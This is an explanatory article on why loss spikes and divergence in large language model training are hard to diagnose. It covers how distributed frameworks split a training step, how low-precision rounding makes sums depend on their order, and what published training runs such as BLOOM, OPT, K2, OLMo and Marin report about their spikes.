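# Why training instability at scale is hard to diagnose in off-the-shelf distributed frameworks

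## Loss spikes and the software a training step passes through

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the network's billions of parameters to improve these predictions. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a batch of text. For a single token, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Each training step uses a fresh batch, and the loss curve plots the loss against the step number. In a healthy run, the curve drops steeply at first and then falls slowly for weeks or months, with small fluctuations from batch to batch.

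A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss, far above that jitter, which may or may not recover. Divergence is a loss that rises and does not come back down, or that becomes NaN ("not a number", the value that computer arithmetic returns for an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity). In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a gallery of curves from real runs, Bekman and Foreman (2024) distinguish spikes that recover fast, recover slowly or never fully recover. A 13-billion-parameter test model for BLOOM, an open multilingual model of 176 billion parameters, spiked many times, sometimes hugely, and recovered each time. IDEFICS-80B recovered slowly from one spike and only partly from another. A 104-billion-parameter forerunner of BLOOM spiked, began to recover and then diverged. Other attempts to train that model diverged without a spike, and after each restart they made a little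 progress before the loss rose again.

Sorting spikes by the shape of the loss curve is useful because teams usually let a run continue after a spike that recovers fast. But the sorting only works in hindsight, and it doesn't identify the cause. The 104-billion-parameter run, for example, looked like a recovery for a while. Bekman and Foreman tend to blame pockets of bad data, but they admit that most of their explanations are "educated guesses". The batch just before a spike usually looks ordinary because the trouble often starts many steps earlier. Batches are also hard to read because they are so large. Each step of BLOOM's training covered 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens (*BLOOM*, 2022).

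### How the frameworks divide a model among GPUs

A model of BLOOM's size does not fit on one GPU during training. *ZeRO* (2019), the paper behind the memory-saving method in Microsoft's DeepSpeed framework, counts 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). Two bytes hold the parameter in a 16-bit format, and two hold its gradient, which measures how the loss changes with that parameter. The other twelve hold the optimizer's more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and two 32-bit running averages. At that rate, BLOOM needs 2.8 terabytes, or at least 36 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs it trained on, not counting activations, which are the intermediate results of the layers. The training run used 384 of these GPUs.

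Each GPU normally runs one process, called a rank. Ranks share results through collective operations. In an all-reduce, every rank contributes an array and receives the sum. A reduce-scatter also sums the arrays, but each rank receives only its own slice of the sum. In an all-gather, every rank contributes a slice and receives the full array.

Data parallelism gives each copy (replica) of the model a different part of the batch and adds up the gradients, so that the copies stay identical. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers. Most of a layer's work is matrix multiplication, and two GPUs can each hold half the columns of a weight matrix, multiply them by the matching half of the input, and add the two partial results with an all-reduce. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a group of consecutive layers, called a stage, and sends the batch through the stages in small portions called microbatches.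 Context parallelism, which suits long texts, splits each sequence into chunks along its length.

A training run can combine several forms of parallelism. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes training steps of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs that used tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together. NVIDIA's *Parallelism Strategies Guide* has a smaller example, Llama 3 70B on 64 GPUs, which uses four-way tensor, four-way pipeline, two-way context and two-way data parallelism. Each rank holds a quarter of each weight matrix in 20 of the 80 layers. It handles half of the 8,192 positions in each sequence and processes 256 of the batch's 512 sequences, one at a time. No rank therefore has a complete weight matrix or sequence that an engineer could compare with a textbook implementation.

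ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) removes the duplication of optimizer state, gradients and parameters across data-parallel replicas. Stage 1 splits the optimizer state. Each data-parallel rank stores and updates one share, and an all-gather at the end of the step gives every rank all the new parameters. Stage 2 also splits the gradients, so a reduce-scatter gives each rank only the summed gradients for its share. Stage 3 also splits the parameters, so a rank must fetch the missing ones whenever it computes a layer. *ZeRO++* (2023), a later paper on reducing this traffic, counts two all-gathers of weights and one reduce-scatter of gradients per step. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 data-parallel ranks, *ZeRO* reports that memory per GPU falls from 120 GB to 31.4, 16.6 and 1.9 GB with stages 1, 2 and 3.

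### The layers of software

A training step passes through several layers of software between the user's script and the chip. The script calls a framework, and the two that matter most here are DeepSpeed and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. The Megatron project's front page, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, distinguishes Megatron Core, a library of building blocks, from Megatron-LM proper, a set of ready-made training scripts that use it. DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM are both built on PyTorch, the general machine-learning library. PyTorch in turn calls more specialised NVIDIA libraries: Transformer Engine for Transformer layers in low-precision training, cuDNN for neural-network kernels (programs that run on the GPU), and NCCL for collective operations.

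A run can combine parts of both frameworks. The BLOOM team used Megatron-DeepSpeed, in which Megatron-LM supplied the Transformer code, tensor parallelism and data loading, and DeepSpeed supplied ZeRO, the pipeline and the general distributed machinery. The team used only ZeRO stage 1. The division between the frameworks has since changed, and NVIDIA's Megatron Core now has settings that match all three ZeRO stages. A framework's name therefore does not show whose code performed each part of a step, and anyone tracing a fault has to work that out for the run at hand.

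| Stage of the step | Code that does the work | What the ranks divide |
|---|---|---|
| Data loader | User's settings, Megatron-LM dataset code, PyTorch loader | The batch, among replicas |
| Forward pass | Megatron or DeepSpeed modules, PyTorch, Transformer Engine, cuDNN | Layers, weight matrices, sequence chunks |
| Loss normalization | User's loss function, then the framework | Loss sums and token counts, on the last pipeline stage |
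| Backward pass | PyTorch autograd, with framework hooks | Gradients, along the same cuts as the weights |
| Collective operations | The framework or PyTorch starts them, NCCL runs them | Partial sums of the gradient |
| Gradient clipping | Megatron or DeepSpeed | Each rank's part of the gradient norm |
| Adam update | Optimizer code from PyTorch or the framework | Running averages and 32-bit parameters, under ZeRO |
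| Checkpoint | Megatron Core or DeepSpeed | Everything; each rank saves its share |

### One training step in order

The data loader delivers token IDs, the labels to predict, and a loss mask, which marks the tokens that count toward the loss. Different replicas must get different text, but ranks that share a replica must work on the same text. If those ranks get different text, the array shapes still match and no error appears.

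As the batch runs through the layers in the forward pass, tensor-parallel ranks add up their partial results inside each layer, pipeline stages pass activations on, and under ZeRO stage 3 the weights arrive just before use. Two common practices in GPU software make this stage hard to inspect. First, the main program normally launches a kernel and moves on without waiting for it to finish, so an error can surface at a later line than the one that caused it. The BLOOM team turned this behavior off, partly to make debugging easier. Second, fused kernels, which the team also used, save time by running several operations together and keeping the intermediate results inside the chip, so those results are not in memory to inspect.

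Loss normalization turns the per-token losses into one number. In NVIDIA's *Quick Start* for Megatron Core, a user-written function multiplies each token's loss by its mask, adds up the results, and divides by the number of counted tokens. A comment in the sample code leaves averaging across replicas to the user. NVIDIA's *Training Entry Points*, written for a newer layer named Megatron Bridge, describes a training loop that does this averaging automatically, either over microbatches or over tokens. If one microbatch has 100 counted tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 300 with an average of 3.0, the average over microbatches is 2.5 and the average over tokens is 2.75. Both are valid, but they weight the text differently, so using one in code written for the other slightly changes the training objective.

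Averaging also dilutes a spike on a single replica. If the loss on one of 64 replicas jumps from 2 to 10, the logged loss goes from 2 to 2.125, which may look like ordinary noise.

The backward pass computes the gradients. PyTorch's autograd system records the operations of the forward pass and runs through them in reverse, so the user never writes this code. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *TTrace*, a paper on finding faults in distributed training, that it is hard to set breakpoints or insert checks in a pass that the library runs by itself. Functions hooked into autograd also start communication during the pass, launching an all-reduce for each group of gradients (a bucket) when it is ready.

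The result of that all-reduce depends on the code. According to PyTorch's documentation, its data-parallel module averages the gradients over all processes. NVIDIA's *Parallelisms Guide* describes a sum over all model copies or, with Megatron's distributed optimizer, a reduce-scatter and later an all-gather of updated parameters. If the result is a sum, other code has to divide it by the number of replicas. Either way, a wrong gradient on one rank becomes the same wrong number on every rank that receives that part of the sum, and a single NaN makes the whole sum NaN, so the result no longer shows which rank the error came from.

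Gradient clipping comes next. It uses the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. In a split model, no rank holds the entire gradient, so the ranks add up their squares with another collective operation. If the norm exceeds a set limit, the code scales the gradient by a factor, which in PyTorch's `torch.nn.utils.clip_grads_with_norm_` is limit / (norm + 0.000001). BLOOM's limit was 1.0, so if the norm had been 5, every entry would have shrunk to a fifth of its value, including those in layers where nothing was wrong.

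Then the optimizer acts. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the update for each parameter θ with gradient g at step t as

```
m_t = β1 · m_(t−1) + (1 − β1) · g_t
v_t = β2 · v_(t−1) + (1 − β2) · g_t²
m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β1^t)
v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β2^t)
θ_t = θ_(t−1) − α · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)
```

Here m is a running average of the gradient, and v, the second moment, is a running average of its square. Both start at zero, and the third and fourth lines correct for that. The learning rate α sets the step size, and ε prevents division by zero. The paper's defaults are α = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸; BLOOM used β2 = 0.95 and a learning rate of at most 0.00006. When a parameter's gradient is steady, m̂/√v̂ is close to 1 and the parameter moves by about α per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If v becomes too small relative to the incoming gradients, the steps grow, and several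 theories of instability build on this effect.

Kingma and Ba also show that a constant factor on all gradients cancels out in Adam, since it multiplies m̂ and √v̂ alike. They count this as an advantage, and in ordinary training it is, but it also hides scaling errors. If the code failed to divide the summed gradients by the number of replicas, say 64, Adam's updates would hardly change. With gradient clipping before Adam, the main symptom would be a gradient norm above the limit at nearly every step.

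Adam also averages past gradients, which delays symptoms. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 0.01, with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, and then a single wrong gradient of −1 gets through. In that step the parameter moves the wrong way by about 0.4α, which is less than its usual step. But m, the running average of the gradient, stays negative, so the parameter keeps moving the wrong way for another 21 steps even though the gradients in those steps are correct.

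Finally, in mixed precision, the optimizer code copies the updated 32-bit parameters back into the low-precision model. An older version of Megatron-LM on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's code server clips the gradients, takes the optimizer step, and then copies the parameters.

A training run periodically saves a checkpoint from which it can resume (every three hours for BLOOM). A full checkpoint contains the parameters, Adam's averages m and v, the random-number state and the position in the data. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint therefore restores any disturbance that m and v had already absorbed when the ranks saved it. Megatron Core can also load a checkpoint into a different layout, for example from two tensor-parallel ranks into four. This keeps the parameters the same but changes the arithmetic in later steps.

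### Low precision and the order of addition

Mixed precision runs most of the forward and backward pass in a short number format and keeps sensitive work in fp32, the ordinary 32-bit format. The 16-bit format fp16 has a narrow range and overflows above 65,504. Another 16-bit format, bf16, covers the same range as fp32 but keeps only 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in fp32. Next to a parameter of 1.0, the nearest bf16 values are about 0.996 and 1.008, so an update of 0.00006 would be lost to rounding. The optimizer therefore needs its own 32-bit copy of each parameter. Megatron Core now also supports 8-bit and 4-bit formats (FP8 and FP4).

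Short formats round nearly every result, and the rounding makes addition depend on its order. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers. So 256 + 1 = 257 has no exact representation. It lies midway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule, round to the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, gives 256. Add the other 1 and the result is 256 again. Start with 1 + 1 = 2, however, and 256 + 2 = 258 is exact:

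- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Suppose three contributions to one entry of a gradient are 256, 1 and 1, added in bf16. A single GPU that adds them from left to right gets 256, because 257 rounds to 256 in bf16. If one GPU holds the 256 and a second holds both ones, the second adds its pair first, and the all-reduce gives 258. Each addition is rounded correctly in both cases. Frameworks make the effect much smaller by accumulating in fp32, but the same thing still happens there with 16,777,216 in place of 256.

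Parallelism splits sums, so any change of layout changes the order of addition. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists where this happens. Tensor parallelism splits the sums inside matrix multiplications, data parallelism and microbatches split the sum over the batch, and context parallelism splits the sums inside attention, the operation that mixes information between positions. NCCL chooses the order in which GPUs combine their parts based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network. Kernels also split sums within a single GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces differences in results on identical hardware to the version of the kernel library and to the batch size, which can change which kernel runs. Some kernels let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so even repeating the same run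 can give a different result.

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on two GPUs and again on four, using tensor parallelism and keeping all else identical, and the training loss differed. Repeating the two-GPU run gave bit-for-bit identical results, so random variation between runs did not cause the difference. Before training, the change of layout altered 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in bf16. Their remedy is to make the sums exact, but this added 12 to 60 percent to the time per step on the larger inputs they tried, which helps explain why frameworks do not do it by default.

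A run can thus be deterministic, giving the same bits every time on the same set-up, without being reproducible on a different one. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run built for outside auditing, stresses this distinction. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that cuDNN's documentation does not guarantee bitwise agreement across GPU architectures.

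These differences are usually harmless to the model, but they make faults harder to find. The obvious test is to run the suspect step on fewer GPUs and compare the results, but these differ even when nothing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues show that one fixed tolerance is not enough to identify a fault, because round-off error builds up from layer to layer and the number formats within one model differ widely in precision. A single rounding can be off by 0.4 percent in bf16 and 0.000006 percent in fp32.

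### Four families of cause

The causes of spikes and divergence fall into four families. One is optimizer dynamics, where the training rule itself becomes unstable even though every part works as designed. Liu, in *Optimization 4 -- Loss Spikes*, got spikes when fitting x² with a network of only four parameters, without dirty data, a distributed framework or a broken chip. Another family is data, where batches contain garbage or are badly shuffled.

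A software fault is a bug in the script, the framework or a library. Silent bugs matter most here because they give wrong results without a crash, a hang or an error message. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, and listed the gap between symptom and cause among the main difficulties of repair. A hardware fault may be obvious, as when BLOOM's training run lost one or two GPUs a week and spare machines took over. It may also be silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong number without raising an error.

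All four of these go through the same averaging, clipping and running averages before they reach the loss curve, so a curve that rises and then recovers fits any of them. Fixing the problem does not necessarily identify its cause either. After the failures at 104 billion parameters, the BLOOM team moved from fp16 to bf16, and *BLOOM* credits the new format with solving the instability. Bekman and Foreman credit three changes: bf16, much cleaner data, and an extra normalization layer after the embedding (the model's first layer). The final model had a single spike, which recovered within 200 steps. The team had already tried the extra layer on the 104-billion-parameter model, still in fp16, and found that it made training much more stable, but *BLOOM* allows that bf16 may make the layer unnecessary. Because all three changes went into the final model together, its stability does not show how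 much each contributed. Telling the families apart requires a comparison in which only one of them varies, which is expensive on hundreds of GPUs.

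## What published training runs report about their spikes

Several teams have published accounts of the spikes in their training runs. The most systematic come from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which defined a spike with a formula, applied it to every step, and also counted the spikes that restarts had removed from the final loss curve.

### Spike counts in K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

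*K2-V2* (2025) covers the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 12.25 trillion tokens, in 1.25 million steps. The team used Megatron Core and Transformer Engine, with bf16 arithmetic, eight-way tensor parallelism and no pipeline. To find spikes, it compares the loss at each step with the median loss over the preceding 1 percent of the run, about 12,500 steps, and expresses the difference in units of ordinary jitter:

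```
z_t = (loss_t − median_t) / (1.4826 · MAD_t)
```

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a loss in the window and the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A score above 5 counts as a spike. With a median loss of 1.60 and a MAD of 0.01, for example, any loss above about 1.674 is a spike. A few huge values barely move the median or the MAD, so one spike doesn't hide the next.

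The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes fell in the first 40 percent of the run, and the first 20 percent was the worst stretch. These counts include spikes in stretches of training that the team discarded when it went back to an earlier checkpoint. Apart from its own brief spikes, the gradient norm started low and drifted upward until about halfway through the run, when most of the run's spikes were already over. It then declined but stayed above its starting level. The parameter norm (the length of the vector of all weights) peaked near step 200,000 and then drifted down.

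A separate monitor watches for spikes during the run and restarts the job only if every loss in a sliding window exceeds one threshold and the largest exceeds a second, higher one. The first condition rules out single noisy steps, and the second rules out high but stable plateaus. When a severe spike appeared near step 464,000, 37 percent of the way through the run, the monitor restarted the job and notified the engineers. The team lets narrow spikes pass and rolls back only for wide ones, which it found sometimes hurt later test results.

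*K2-V2* gives no cause for the spike near step 464,000. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, it attributes spikes in general to aggressive learning-rate schedules and to lag in Adam's running averages. The team's own evidence comes from small-scale trials, in which poorly tuned optimizer settings made spikes more frequent.

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the same team applied the same score to the pre-training of six models, this time with its own framework, xLLM. The largest has 375 billion parameters and trained in two phases on different data. It and the 36B model are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts.

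| Run | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on erased branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B (MoE) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B (MoE), phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B (MoE), phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches at every step, as did the 7B and 32B models. But the 3.7B model had about seven times as many spikes as the 36B, and the 7B about five times as many as the 32B. So batch content alone does not determine whether the loss spikes. The comparison is rough, because the score measures each loss against that model's own jitter, and the models differ in architecture.

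Except in the 0.9B run, the timing of spikes also differed from K2-V2. Only 43 to 67 percent of spikes in the other runs fell in the first 40 percent of the schedule, compared with 91 percent in the 0.9B run. The 0.9B run lowered its learning rate gradually, as K2-V2 had, while the other runs kept it at its peak. The team suspects this explains the difference, though the 0.9B run also differed in size, data and length.

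Restarts can be misleading, as one episode in phase 1 of the 375B run shows. At about step 199,555, a spike raised the loss from 0.9 to roughly 18, and the job restarted from its checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue.

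Random hardware errors are an unlikely cause because they would be unlikely to recur at the same five steps. A bad batch would explain the repeats, but if the replay from step 196,000 read the same batches, it got through the bad one safely. The best explanation is that the training state saved at step 199,500 was already disturbed, perhaps so that only certain batches could destabilize it. A software fault that depends on the saved state would also fit.

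### Gradient norms and repeated text

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, describes instability in an earlier model, OLMo-0424. That model's loss spiked, its gradient norm spiked more often, and the larger gradient spikes often came before loss spikes. The gradient norm also grew slowly over the run, and spikes became more frequent as it grew. In the OLMo team's experiments, larger models spiked more often.

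In K2-Horizon, by contrast, the 3.7B and 7B models spiked more than the 32B. This may be because the K2 team set lower learning rates for its larger dense models, from 0.0004 at 3.7B down to 0.00015 at 32B.

In K2's 375B run, the gradient norm gave at most ten steps' warning of a spike. *K2-Horizon* models the chance that a spike starts at a given step, using the gradient norm of the steps before it. In phase 1, each standard deviation of extra (log) gradient norm over the last ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. Spikes began about once per 800 steps, so an increase of one standard deviation raises the chance at any one step to only about 1 in 400. The gradient norm 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable, and the K2 team cautions that the late rise may already be part of the spike.

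Much of this short lead comes from the order of events within a step. The optimizer updates the weights last, so an oversized gradient at step t can't raise the loss until step t+1. A one-step lead is therefore little help in finding out why the gradient jumped.

The OLMo team also found many long runs of repeated n-grams (short sequences of tokens) in the batches where spikes occurred. These runs could trigger a spike, but whether they did depended on the state of the model. The same sequence could make a larger model spike but not a smaller one, or cause a spike in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. It also appeared in batches that caused no spike. The team removed documents with 32 or more consecutive repeats and masked such sequences in the loss. This eliminated many gradient spikes but not all, and it had no effect on the slow growth of the gradient norm.

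OLMo 2 differed from its predecessor in eight ways intended to improve stability, and the team tested several of them separately. The team scored spikes as the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 values. In a test run with a deliberately short learning-rate warmup, a new weight initialization cut the score for the gradient norm from 0.40 to 0.03. Moving the normalization layers and adding QK-norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors that attention compares, cut it from 0.108 to 0.069, but only when combined. These tests are better evidence that the changes helped than the smoother curve of the final run, which also used different data.

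The same report describes a discrepancy between two implementations of z-loss, a penalty the OLMo team added to keep the model's final outputs from growing too large. The FlashAttention library's version and a plain PyTorch version gave the same loss in the forward pass but behaved differently in the backward pass, probably because of precision. The difference did not harm the training loss or the test results. The team still discarded the branch that had used a different version and retrained from the point where the two curves had separated.

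### Remedies in PaLM, OPT and GLM-130B

The best-known remedy for spikes comes from PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, reports that the PaLM team saw about 20 spikes and, each time, went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that seemed to have triggered it.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, described training Meta's OPT-175B on 992 GPUs. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They chose the checkpoint partly by its loss scale, a factor by which fp16 training multiplies the loss so that small gradients do not round to zero. Software lowers this factor when numbers overflow, and it had tended to crash toward zero when the loss diverged. They also required the size of the last layer's activations to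 fall after the restart.

The team tried other changes during the run:

- Early in training, a lower gradient-clipping limit (0.3 in place of 1.0) helped stability.
- Plain stochastic gradient descent, an optimizer without Adam's running average of squared gradients, soon stopped making progress, and the team returned to AdamW (Adam with weight decay, a slight shrinking of the weights at each step).
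- Resetting the loss scale helped with some divergences but not all.
- A newer version of Megatron reduced the pressure on activation norms and also ran faster.

The Megatron upgrade matters to anyone who trains with off-the-shelf software because it changed one of the quantities the team used to judge stability, though it does not show that the old version had a bug. During the same two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team removed more than 100 machines from the job. A divergence in this run could therefore follow soon after a change of machines, software or learning rate.

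*GLM-130B* (2022) describes a bilingual model trained in low precision, whose loss spikes became more frequent over time, often for no clear reason. Some recovered by themselves. Others came a few steps after a sudden rise in the gradient norm and ended in a high loss or NaN. The abnormal gradients usually came from the embedding layer, so the team scaled that layer's gradient down. The final run diverged only three times, late in training, and shrinking the embedding gradient further helped each time. This fix is more specific than a rollback because it targets the layer where the symptom appeared, but it does not explain why that layer's gradients grew so large.

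### Marin, DeepSeek-V4 and other recent runs

Marin, an open project that trains models on Google's TPU chips, trained its 32-billion-parameter model with the same recipe it had used for an 8B model without trouble. The 32B model spiked from early on, but it recovered quickly each time, so the team let the run continue. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the persistent spikes to around step 70,000.

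To counter the spikes, the team lowered the gradient norm's clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2 at about step 56,400, because the norm was typically about 0.2. At about step 72,200 it began to clip the optimizer's updates as well, because spikes in the update norm always came before spikes in the gradient norm. It also skipped steps whose update was more than two standard deviations above the recent average. These measures may have made the spikes milder, but they did not stop them. The team also accidentally turned off update clipping for a few thousand steps before step 80,000, which may have made things worse.

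Around step 80,000 the loss rose and never settled back to its old level. In a report written during the repair, Marin's engineer said of this spike, "I dunno why." From the checkpoint at step 80,000 the team tried three approaches:

- Rebuilding the optimizer's state kept the run stable for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned.
- Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole, spiked slightly later, and eventually the loss climbed.
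- With QK-norm added and the learning rate warmed up again over 1,000 steps, the loss recovered within 200 to 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared for the next 80,000.

All three attempts started from the same weights, which makes this the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the published runs. It is good evidence that QK-norm cured the instability, though the warmup also changed. The cause is less certain. The Marin team concluded that the problem was in the attention layers, but QK-norm could also protect a model against bad batches or oversized updates that start elsewhere. The run used JAX on TPUs, not Megatron or DeepSpeed, so spikes like these can occur without a fault in the GPU frameworks.

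*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the same difficulty at a larger scale. Its biggest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for each token. Most of its weights were trained with Muon. Rollbacks restored the run for a while, but the spikes came back. The team found that spikes always occurred with outliers (abnormally large values) in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that the routing network seemed to make them worse. It adopted Anticipatory Routing, which stops the routing network and the rest of the model from changing in lockstep, and a clamp that limits extreme values in the feed-forward layers. The team says it does not fully understand why these fixes work.

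Muon has no running average of squared gradients, so Adam's second moment cannot directly explain instability in the weights that Muon updates. DeepSeek still used AdamW for the embedding, the output layer and the normalization weights, so Adam could have contributed. Other large Muon runs have finished without a spike.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a gentler, automated remedy used in training Ling, a 300-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When the loss spikes, the software skips that update and puts the text back into the data at a random later point. If the spike persists, it lowers the learning rate. The Ling team found that narrow spikes do little harm, while wide ones can push benchmark scores close to random guessing.

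### Why recovery proves little

A rollback restores older parameters and older values of Adam's m and v. It also restarts the software, which clears any fault that had built up in memory. Unless the run is deterministic, rounding errors will differ slightly, and the new job may run on different machines. PaLM's remedy also skipped data, and OPT's lowered the learning rate. If the loss then stays stable, any of these changes may be the reason.

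The table uses the four families of cause (optimizer dynamics, data, software faults and hardware faults) and assumes that a replay reads the same batches unless the remedy changes them.

| Remedy | What changes | Causes still possible if the loss recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the latest checkpoint | Rounding, timing, perhaps machines | Optimizer dynamics, software, hardware |
| Roll back further | The same, plus an older model and optimizer state | Optimizer dynamics, software, hardware |
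| Roll back and change machines | The same, with new chips for certain | Optimizer dynamics, software, hardware |
| Roll back and skip the batch | State, rounding, data | All four |
| Roll back and lower the learning rate | State, rounding, size of every update | All four |
| Tighten gradient clipping | Size of the largest updates | All four |

Where the table omits data as a possible cause, this rules out only batches that would cause a spike in any state of the model. Data could still be the cause if a batch is harmful only in certain states, as the OLMo team's repeated n-grams were. Clipping and lowering the learning rate are especially uninformative about the cause because they reduce the effect of a wrong gradient from any source.

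A single recovery can also be luck. At step 199,538 of the K2-Horizon run, one of the six attempts got through without any remedy. If a team had skipped a batch on that attempt, the recovery would have looked like convincing evidence that the batch was bad.

The only direct test of PaLM's remedy comes from much smaller models. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) provoked spikes with high learning rates, then skipped the batches that triggered them and restored the optimizer's earlier state. This only postponed the next spikes. Masking the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss suppressed visible spikes but made the model learn less well. They conclude that the weakness lies in the parameters, the optimizer state or both, and not only in the data. A few thousand steps without a spike after a rollback are therefore weak evidence that the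 problem has gone away.

A different outcome on new machines does not prove that the old ones were faulty, because training is usually not deterministic. Adept, an AI company, describes a run whose loss suddenly became NaN. Its engineers restarted from the last good checkpoint on the same machines, and the NaN appeared again, but at a different step. They found this suspicious but not conclusive, for the same reason.

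More careful teams still tend to change several things together. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes training models of molecules and seeing the loss jump and never recover. The jumps stopped after the team moved the normalization layers and lowered β2, the setting that controls how long Adam remembers past squared gradients. Ablations (tests that vary one part of the design at a time) indicated that both changes were important. The team also found that models with fewer than ten layers did not spike and that smaller batches brought spikes on sooner. These tests are much stronger evidence than a run that recovered after a fix, but they required many extra training runs.

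### What logbooks leave out

Training logbooks do not include control runs. To run them, a team would have to test each suspect change from the same checkpoint enough times to rule out chance. Changing or keeping the batch, the learning rate and the machines already gives eight combinations, and a team with a deadline has little reason to keep testing once one of them works.

Published loss curves also hide much of the instability. Of the 267 spikes in phase 1 of K2-Horizon's largest run, 184 were on erased branches, so the final model's curve shows fewer than a third of them. The total counts a spike again each time a replay repeats it, so a stretch that keeps spiking can account for many of them. Most reports do not count erased spikes, and a run described as "stable" may be one whose team rolled back early.

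Published accounts are also a selective sample. *ML Engineering* (2024), a handbook that collects public training logbooks, lists only three from 2022, for BLOOM, OPT-175B and GLM-130B. The OPT logbook is 114 pages long, according to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model. Teams whose runs failed beyond repair have less to publish, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their logs private. The published accounts therefore can't be used to estimate how often spikes happen or how often each cause is responsible.

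Reports often offer only a guess about the cause. *BioMatrix* (2026), on a model of biological sequences, structures and text, says that its mixed data most likely produced occasional high-gradient batches that triggered the spikes, but the team did not test this. To check for lasting harm, the team evaluated checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful difference.

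Held-out loss can sometimes help identify why training loss shifted. Near step 190,000 of Marin's run, during a final stage with new data, the training loss shifted and did not return to its earlier level, much like a bad spike. The loss on held-out data did not move, so the model was probably fine and the training data had changed. The team traced the shift to its shuffling method, which picked examples at a fixed stride through the dataset and could serve long stretches of similar text. It restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle, and the shift disappeared. The restart also replaced part of the mathematics data, so the recovery alone would not have identified the cause. The steady held-out loss was better evidence, and the team had it before the restart.

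## Theories of why the optimizer becomes unstable

Correct code on healthy hardware can still produce a loss spike. Liu's four-parameter network, fitted to x², was one example, and Adam spikes even on a single-variable loss function.

### Quiet layers in very large models

In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), Molybog, Albert and colleagues argued that Adam can reach a state in which its update is large but nearly uncorrelated with the direction that lowers the loss. Their evidence came from Meta's training runs of models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The two smallest models showed no explosive divergence, the 65B model was moderately unstable, and the 546B model had prominent spikes, most of which recovered within about a dozen steps without intervention.

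Around two of those spikes, the team plotted the gradient norm of each layer. The gradients of the early layers were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the later layers, and four layers had norms below 10⁻⁸, the value of the constant ε in Adam's denominator. Once a layer's gradients are smaller than ε, ε dominates the denominator and the layer's weights almost stop changing.

Molybog and colleagues think a spike then develops as follows. The frozen layer's gradient is nearly the same at every step, because its weights hardly change and the batches are large enough to average out most of the noise. The later layers keep learning, and eventually a batch requires different features from the early layer. The early layer's gradient jumps above ε, so ε no longer keeps the updates small. Because the recent gradients were so similar, nearly every parameter in the layer starts to move by about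 the full learning rate. This makes the next gradient larger still, and the cycle continues until the gradients vary enough from step to step.

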